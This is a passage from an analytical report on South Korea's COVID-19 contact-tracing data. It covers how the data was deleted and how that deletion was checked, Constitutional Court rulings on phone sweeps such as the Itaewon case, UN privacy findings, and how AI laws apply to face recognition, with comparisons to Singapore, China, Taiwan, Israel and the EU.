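The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the national privacy regulator, came closest to checking whether the data had been deleted. Koo's *PIPC* reports on the commission's inspection of eight data systems run by the health authorities, published in November 2021. The commission found that the systems processed data lawfully, and had the authorities replace resident registration numbers with birth dates where possible. It also planned to require a clear legal basis for keeping the data of patients and vaccinated people permanently, which suggests that someone intended to keep it. The inspection did not establish that EISS had deleted any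 patient's phone or card records.

Seoul had promised to use the data from the Itaewon phone sweep only for disease control. According to Kim, in *The Personal Information Protection Commission Reviews Video Surveillance on COVID-19 Quarantine Data*, the PIPC confirmed on 16 September 2020 that the city had destroyed the data after texting 10,000 people. Kim gives no date for the destruction. The commission inspected by video conference, which was a reasonable way to question officials during an epidemic but would have made it hard to find any remaining copies.

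The confirmation that the data was destroyed refers to 10,000 people, but city staff later reported sending texts to 57,536 people who had been near the clubs. The confirmation may therefore cover only the first list, and the rest cannot tell from it whether the city destroyed their details too.

By then the city had used the method again. Koo reports in *'Hidden Rally Visitors' 10,576 Identified Using Base Station Data* that in August 2020 the city obtained a list of 10,576 people whose phones had been near a rally at Gwanghwamun, in central Seoul. The purpose was still to find infections, so this was not function creep. But the list would have been useful to anyone who wanted to know who attended political rallies. Kim's account of the September inspection does not mention the list.

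The data known to have gone to researchers were clinical. In June 2020 officials let researchers apply for anonymised records of about 5,500 patients, including test results, existing illnesses and severity, according to Asia Economy's *Clinical Epidemiological Data of 5,500 COVID-19 Confirmed Cases to Be Released*. The release did not include phone locations or card payments, which are harder to anonymise.

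### Does one health agency keep the data safe?

Korean legal scholars have argued that South Korea had two built-in protections against function creep. The KDCA, a single agency with a narrow public-health mandate, keeps the databases. Its power to collect the data comes from an infectious disease law, so the government would need another legal basis to collect them for any other purpose.

The legal point holds for new data, because officials could not use Article 76-2 to demand someone's card records without an infectious disease to trace. But the article covers infectious diseases in general, so EISS could later be used to trace mpox without a new law. The law was intended to allow such uses, but its breadth also means that the system remains available after one epidemic ends.

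Data already collected are less secure. Singapore also gathered its data for public health, but police could obtain them under a general power until parliament restricted it. A tracing law can reliably prevent this only if it explicitly blocks other legal powers to obtain the data. The Korean rule against other uses applies to bodies that receive data from the ministry, and it is not clear that it would block a court warrant served on the KDCA.

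Keeping the data at one agency also protects only that agency's copy. The KDCA passed the Itaewon list to Seoul, and the phone and card companies still had the original records from which they had supplied EISS. This may be the best reason to expect few police requests to the KDCA, because detectives can seek phone records from the operators under ordinary criminal law. EISS would add the corrected route, with an investigator's notes on who met whom.

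A health mandate also does not help much if the people in charge have other jobs. Feng, who ordered the red codes in Zhengzhou, was also a senior official in the city's Party commission for political and legal affairs, which oversees the police and courts. South Korea's institutions are far more independent than Zhengzhou's, and no police use of EISS records for an unrelated crime seems to have come to light. But the KDCA does not publish a count of outside requests, so such a request could easily have gone unnoticed.

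### What a credible deletion needs

Anyone can announce that data are gone. To believe it, an outsider needs a deadline fixed in advance, a list of the copies and backups covered, a check by someone other than the holder, and a published result. The announced deletions meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| Records | Deadline | Copies covered | Outside check | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
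| Singapore's tracing data | Set by a minister | Contact data, registration details, back-end systems | None announced | Yes, with one exception named |
| Seoul's Itaewon phone lists | None published | Not specified | Privacy regulator, by video | Yes, but undated |
| South Korea's electronic entry logs | Four weeks | Seven organisations' databases | Privacy regulator | Yes, with totals |
| EISS phone and card records | "Without delay" | Not specified | Regulator checked lawfulness | No deletion announced |

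Singapore's experience shows why it matters which copies of the data have been deleted. In February 2023 the health minister announced that the ministry had deleted all identifiable tracing data from its own servers, according to Mothership (2023). A year later, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, disclosed that the government had kept users' registration details until then in case a new variant required a quick restart. It reported that, as of 1 February 2024, the government had deleted everything except the data from the May 2020 murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. Since the suspect did not have the app, those data presumably concern other people. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024)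 called for a published audit to confirm the deletion.

South Korea's entry logs had the best outside check on deletion. Kang's *PIPC Confirms Destruction of All 5.7 Billion QR Code and Safe Call* reports that in March 2022 the PIPC inspected the seven organisations that held the logs and confirmed that about 5.7 billion records had been deleted. But 127 of the 600 venues inspected still had handwritten logs. The check on electronic records also had a gap, because the commission's list of databases did not include EISS, which had received details from the roughly 20 million QR records that investigators used.

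When China's national travel code closed in December 2022, the three state phone companies promised to delete the data behind it. In March 2023 the eastern city of Wuxi announced that it had destroyed more than a billion COVID-19 records, with an outside auditor and notaries taking part. In principle, this was a stronger check than Singapore's. But Wuxi could delete only the data it held, and the Associated Press found that by 2022 provinces were sharing data and connecting to a national database of test results. The number of records Wuxi deleted therefore doesn't show how many remain elsewhere.

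Taiwan has a more precise written rule. Under a procedure from October 2023, *接觸者健康追蹤管理系統資料封存及刪除作業*, Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control can use contact-tracing data for 180 days after the last person linked to a case finishes health monitoring. The system then seals the file, and staff can no longer view, download or change it. The agency then deletes the sealed data, the copy in its separate data warehouse and any files the warehouse has generated from it. The 180 days are counted separately for each case, so deletion doesn't depend on anyone declaring the epidemic over. Someone outside the agency would still need to check that the deletions happen.

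South Korea's general privacy law used to exempt data that authorities processed temporarily in a public-health emergency, but an amendment in force since September 2023 removed that exemption. Agencies must ordinarily delete data they no longer need, unless another law requires them to keep it. As of December 2026, the KDCA does not appear to have published a deadline for deleting the phone and card records in EISS.

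## 2018 to 2026: court rulings and the safeguards they required

South Korea's privacy regulator could check whether health officials had followed the Infectious Disease Act, but only the Constitutional Court could decide whether the Act gave them too much power. The court did not rule on the Itaewon phone sweep until April 2024. By then it had found fault with two similar practices by police and prosecutors, but it let the health authorities' practice stand.

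### What the court had told police and prosecutors

The Constitutional Court recognised a right to control one's own personal data in 2005. In 2018 it held that a prosecutor had infringed this right, and the freedom of communications, by collecting the identities of everyone whose phone had connected to a single base station. Prosecutors already needed a court's permission for such a search, but that was not enough to make the practice constitutional. Parliament later amended the law so that investigators may request a particular base station's records only when other methods would not work.

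The second ruling concerned less revealing data that investigators requested far more often. Under the Telecommunications Business Act, they could ask a phone company without a warrant for a customer's name, resident registration number, address, phone number and subscription dates. Nobody had to tell the customer. Cannataci (2021), in *Mission to the Republic of Korea*, put the number of warrantless requests for telecoms data at 6.4 million to 9.3 million a year, compared with about 300,000 requests that required a warrant. Joseph Cannataci was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on privacy, an independent expert who reports to its Human Rights Council, and had visited the country in July 2019.

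Some customers had to ask their phone companies to learn that investigative agencies had requested their data. In July 2022 the Constitutional Court of Korea ruled in their favour on the law itself but dismissed their complaints about individual requests. Its decision, *Case on Request for Communications Data by Investigative Agencies* (2022), left the provision in force until the end of 2023 to give parliament time to amend it.

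The Constitutional Court of Korea faulted the provision because it did not require that people be told when the police had obtained their data. People who do not know about a request cannot challenge it. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation that had submitted a brief in the case, welcomed this part of the ruling but criticised the court for not also requiring a warrant. One of the judges, Lee Jong-seok, also went further in a separate opinion, calling the provision disproportionate because the grounds for a request were too broad and no rules limited how long investigators could keep the data. Lee added that a name, birth date, address and phone number would be enough to identify a suspect or victim, without the registration number that links a person's other records.

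The Infectious Disease Act's rules on notice and deletion already met some of these objections. But the Act did not require a court's permission or the use of other methods first, both of which were required for a prosecutor's sweep after 2018.

### The complaint about Itaewon

On 29 July 2020, a person whose details the authorities had collected in the sweep complained to the Constitutional Court, backed by several activist groups. According to Kwon (권), the complainant argued that the Act was too vague about whose data officials could collect, and that it was irrational to suspect people of infection merely because their phones had connected to a nearby antenna. The complainant also argued that the search invaded privacy and was a poor way to prevent disease, because it included people who were at no risk.

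The complaint also relied on the freedom of communications, the general freedom to act as one chooses, and equality. On equality, the complainant argued that the authorities had picked one area and one period without a reasonable standard. The complainant also argued that singling out the people who had been there could stigmatise them, which was a realistic fear after the headlines about gay clubs.

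The court first had to decide whether it could still rule on the complaint, because the KDCA had destroyed its copy of the details before the complaint arrived. The court normally dismisses a case once the alleged violation has ended, but it made an exception because the authorities might use the power again and the constitutional question was important. Kwon considers this correct because the Act requires officials to delete the data, so applying the normal rule strictly would prevent almost anyone from challenging a sweep.

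On 25 April 2024 the court rejected the complaint on its merits. Kwon's account summarizes the court's reasoning under the four parts of the proportionality test. It does not give separate outcomes for the claims about equality, communications and freedom of action, or mention a vote count or a dissent.

### How the sweep fared on each part of the test

The court accepted that stopping an epidemic and protecting lives was a legitimate aim. The complainant's case did not depend on denying this.

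The court also found that collecting the data was a suitable way to pursue the aim. A measure passes this part of the test if it helps to some degree, and a text message could reach a club visitor who had left a false number at the door. But the records were weak evidence that any particular person had been exposed. In another case, the Supreme Court of Korea (2023) dismissed the appeal of a customer who had sued the phone company KT to disclose which antennas the customer's phone had used. The lower court had reasoned that such records show the location of the antenna, not the customer, partly because they are imprecise. If that is right, it is odd that the same kind of record can make someone a suspected contact.

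The court held that the authorities had kept the intrusion to a minimum. This is the weakest part of the ruling, at least as Kwon reports it, because there were alternatives. One was anonymous testing, which had begun in Seoul only two days before the KDCA requested the complainant's details, so nobody could yet know how many visitors it would attract. The government could have sent an alert to every phone in the country, asking anyone who had been in Itaewon that week to get tested. Or the phone companies could have texted the customers on their own lists without giving the authorities their names.

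None of these alternatives would have been quite as effective. People ignore general alerts, and without names, officials can't check the list against other records or follow up with people who don't get tested. The court could reasonably have decided that these drawbacks were too serious during an outbreak. But the legal test requires it to compare the alternatives, and Kwon criticises the court for not properly considering whether people should have some protection before officials collect their data.

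Finally, the court gave the public interest in preventing infection more weight than the loss of privacy. The HUN-REN research network in Hungary, which has collected pandemic rulings from around the world, summarizes the ruling in much the same way. The court knew how the sweep intruded on privacy, but without a published count of the infections that only the sweep had found, it had no measure of the benefit.

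### Why disease control got more room than crime

The complainant's supporters had relied on the 2018 ruling. Kwon does not report how the court distinguished that ruling from this case, but there are good reasons to treat the two kinds of sweep differently.

When a prosecutor searches a crowd for one offender, everyone else on the list gains nothing and may come under suspicion. A health authority's text message can help the person who receives it, who may be infected without knowing it and about to visit an elderly parent. The message from Seoul asked people to take a free test. A mistake could take up their afternoon and cause some embarrassment, whereas a mistake in a criminal investigation could lead to an arrest.

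Delay also does more harm in an epidemic than in a criminal investigation, where antenna records are just as informative a week later, provided the phone company keeps them. South Korea used an incubation period of 14 days, so for someone infected on 5 May, the last night of the holiday, it ended on 19 May. Six days were left when the KDCA made its request on 13 May.

Supporters of the law can add that the authorities took only names and contact details, not the content of calls or a record of where each person went next, and had to delete the data afterwards. South Korea also avoided a general lockdown in 2020, although it closed nightclubs and limited gatherings. If sweeps helped to make that possible, a small loss of privacy for some 57,000 people helped prevent a much larger loss of freedom for 51 million. This is the best argument for the law, but nobody has shown how much the sweeps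 contributed.

The main argument against the law is that it let officials decide how large an area to search, without requiring a judge to approve the number of antennas, the dates or the minimum stay. Almost everyone on the resulting list was uninfected, and most had probably never entered a club. The case for treating disease differently from crime is also weaker when a list is sensitive for some other reason, as it was when Seoul searched in August 2020 for people who had been near a political rally.

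A single judge on call could have reviewed Seoul's sweeps within hours. Seoul is known to have carried out one large search in May 2020 and another in August, possibly with several requests in each. Urgent cases could have gone ahead on condition that a judge reviewed them the next day. People often object that judges would be too slow or too few, but that objection is stronger for ordinary police requests, which are much more common than sweeps. Cannataci estimated that reviewing 6.4 million telecoms requests a year would take 500 to 800 new judges or similarly trained staff. Each would handle 8,000 to 12,800 requests a year, or 32 to 51 per working day, which leaves little time for each one.

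A judge's review would add less to an ordinary patient trace, because the positive test already determines whose records officials may open and the 14-day limit determines how far back they may go. With little left to decide, the judge would probably approve nearly every request.

### The UN's findings

Cannataci finished the report in April 2021, three years before the Itaewon ruling. He concluded that South Korea's measures generally had a legal basis, but that a significant amount of the data collection was neither necessary nor proportionate for certain periods, especially between January and June 2020.

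The evidence for this conclusion is mostly about publication. Cannataci cites research showing that route notices contained unnecessary personal details, including patients' family relationships. This is strong evidence against the notices, but it has much less bearing on EISS. The report does not examine the Itaewon sweep separately.

Cannataci also credits the government with recognising and correcting most of its mistakes. From February 2021, for example, people could write a personal code of four digits and two letters on paper visitor lists instead of a phone number. Nobody could call or text the code, which protected visitors from curious staff and other customers, but officials could convert it into a phone number when they urgently needed to reach someone.

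Cannataci reached no firm conclusion on whether the tracing as a whole was justified. In spring 2021 there were still about 530 new cases a day, close to the peak of the first wave, despite the intrusive measures. The report calls for more data over a longer period. The high case numbers made it harder to credit tracing with the low numbers of 2020, but they do not prove that tracing failed, since there might have been more cases without it.

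The report's most detailed proposal is for a new commission of judges, technical staff and former investigators to oversee the police and the intelligence service. It would have full access to their databases, make surprise checks at least once a month, and review surveillance before and after it happened. Cannataci did not propose such oversight for the KDCA, although the same powers would have let outsiders check who had looked at EISS records and why. The report also recommends giving the PIPC, the privacy regulator that inspected the tracing systems, more control over its budget and staff.

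### Rulings after the emergency

The Itaewon ruling came 1,366 days after the complaint, and almost a year after South Korea had lowered its COVID-19 alert from the highest level. Other cases were slow too:

| Subject | Complaint filed | Decision | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police requests for customer data | May 2016 | July 2022 | 2,255 | Law faulted for lack of notice |
| Itaewon phone sweep | July 2020 | April 2024 | 1,366 | Rejected on the merits |
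| Limit on the size of rallies | May 2021 | December 2023 | 937 | Dismissed without review |
| Criminal penalty for holding a church service | June 2021 | June 2024 | 1,095 | Law upheld |
| Ban on in-person worship | July 2021 | September 2023 | 795 | Dismissed without review |

The law requires the court to decide cases within 180 days, but the court treats this limit as guidance. Its average time to decide a case rose from 589 days in 2020 to 809 in 2023. In the Itaewon case, the parties had exchanged most of their written arguments by the end of 2021, and in 2023 they filed almost nothing on the main issues. Kwon argues that delays like this made the protection of rights less credible, because rulings came after the restrictions had ended.

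Even a ruling within 180 days would have come only in January 2021, too late for the complainant, whose data the KDCA had already destroyed, and for the people near the August rally. But it could have set rules for the rest of the pandemic. Israel's Supreme Court, by comparison, restricted the Shin Bet's phone tracking two days after routine searches began, and ruled in April 2020 that the tracking needed a proper law.

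The two dismissals in the table also show, as Kwon points out, that a complaint could fail whether it challenged the law or an official order. The court dismissed the complaint about worship because the Infectious Disease Act did not itself close any churches, so the complainants had to wait for an official order. It dismissed the complaint about rallies because that limit was an official order, which the complainant should have challenged in an administrative court first. By the time the court explained this to the rally organiser, the 90-day deadline for going to an administrative court had long passed.

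Administrative courts were much faster. In October 2020, one allowed a protest with nine cars and nine people the day before it was due, and set conditions to stop it growing. In July 2021, a court partly suspended the ban on in-person worship three days after churches sued. The Constitutional Court can also act quickly. In January 2021, it issued an interim order that let people with COVID-19 take the bar exam, its only such order in a COVID-19 case.

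Quick interim orders would have done little for the people in the phone sweep, however. The protest organisers knew about the ban in advance and could ask a court to lift it, but people in Itaewon learned of the search from a text sent after the city had their names. Kwon suggests adding a review procedure to the Act and including the courts in official epidemic plans. Only a check before the city received the data could have protected the people on the list.

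### Comparing the safeguards

The four main systems in South Korea and Israel had quite different protections:

| | EISS | Itaewon sweep | Shin Bet tracking | Split QR log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | Health officials, with approval from the police or card association | Health authorities; no judge | Government, with approval from a parliamentary committee | Government ordered venues to keep logs; health authorities requested names |
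| Whose data | Confirmed patients, possibly also "highly suspected" cases | Everyone near the clubs for over 30 minutes | Patients and anyone whose phone was near theirs | Everyone entering a listed venue |
| Time limit | 14 days of records | A fixed period around the holiday | 14 days of records; from July 2020, authorisation for up to 21 days at a time | Four weeks of storage |
| Notice | Before collection | Text after collection | Text to patients, then to contacts | Visitors scanned their own code |
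| Deletion | "Without delay"; none announced | Confirmed for 10,000 people, undated | Required by law; auditor found failures | Automatic; regulator confirmed it |
| Outside audit | Privacy regulator checked lawfulness | Privacy regulator, by video | State auditor, with published reports | Privacy regulator inspected all seven holders |
| Published error rates | None | None for the sweep alone | Positive share and results of appeals | None |

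Some of these safeguards can prevent harm, including EISS's case numbers and the division of the QR log between two holders. Time limits can too, because nobody can misuse records that officials never requested. Prior approval can also prevent harm if the person who gives it is independent and sometimes refuses. The Israeli committee refused to renew the tracking, but only after about a year.

Audits, court rulings and notice given after collection come too late to prevent the first intrusion. They can still lead to compensation or a correction, and they may deter officials who expect to be found out. Deletion also comes after the original search, but it guards against function creep, the later use of the data for other purposes.

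Error rates become available only after a system has been used, but they can prevent harm the next time it is used. Israel's auditor published the share of people flagged by phone tracking who tested positive in October 2020, and the Supreme Court had that figure when it restricted the tracking the following March. South Korea's court still had no such figure for the sweep in 2024. Seoul could have produced one within a few weeks in 2020 by checking which people on its phone list later tested positive and excluding those tracers had already found.

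In South Korea, the QR log had the best protections but also recorded the most people. The sweep covered far fewer people and had the weakest protections in place beforehand, so the safeguards did not match how much each system intruded on people who were not infected.

### Face recognition and the new AI laws

The Constitutional Court has not ruled on whether officials may use face recognition to trace patients. A related case concerned the Ministry of Justice's use of travellers' photographs from Incheon Airport. Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data to Private AI* reports that the judges unanimously dismissed the complaints in February 2026 without considering the merits. The project had ended in December 2021, the facial data no longer existed, and the ministry said it had no plans for a similar project.

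In the Itaewon case, the KDCA had also destroyed its data, but the court still ruled because another outbreak was likely. The distinction is logical, but it means an agency can avoid a ruling by stopping a project after a public outcry, deleting the data and promising not to repeat it. The complainants had waited about four years, and the dismissal left the law on facial data as unclear as before.

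South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, fills only part of this gap. It places duties on businesses and public bodies that supply "high-impact" AI, such as managing its risks, providing human supervision and keeping records, but does not ban any use of AI outright. Suppliers need only make an effort to assess the AI's effects on people's basic rights. The list of high-impact uses includes analysing faces for criminal investigations or arrests. Tracing a patient is neither, so a system like the one planned in Bucheon would count as high-impact only under another heading, such as health care or decisions by public bodies. The Act exempts AI used only for defence or national security and has no separate exception for epidemics.

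Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban covers law enforcement, so it would not stop a health authority from searching recorded footage for a patient. But the Act classes software that identifies people at a distance as high-risk, which means the supplier must test it, document its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it.

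A national regulator could loosen these requirements in an epidemic. It may temporarily allow a high-risk system into use before its assessment is complete if there are exceptional reasons to do with public security or people's lives and health. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. The original date holds only if that proposal did not become law before then.

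Software that only ranks contacts for testing is harder to classify. The EU's high-risk list includes systems that prioritise emergency calls and emergency patients but does not mention contact tracing. Neither law would have affected the Itaewon sweep, because the phone companies could find everyone near the clubs with an ordinary database search.
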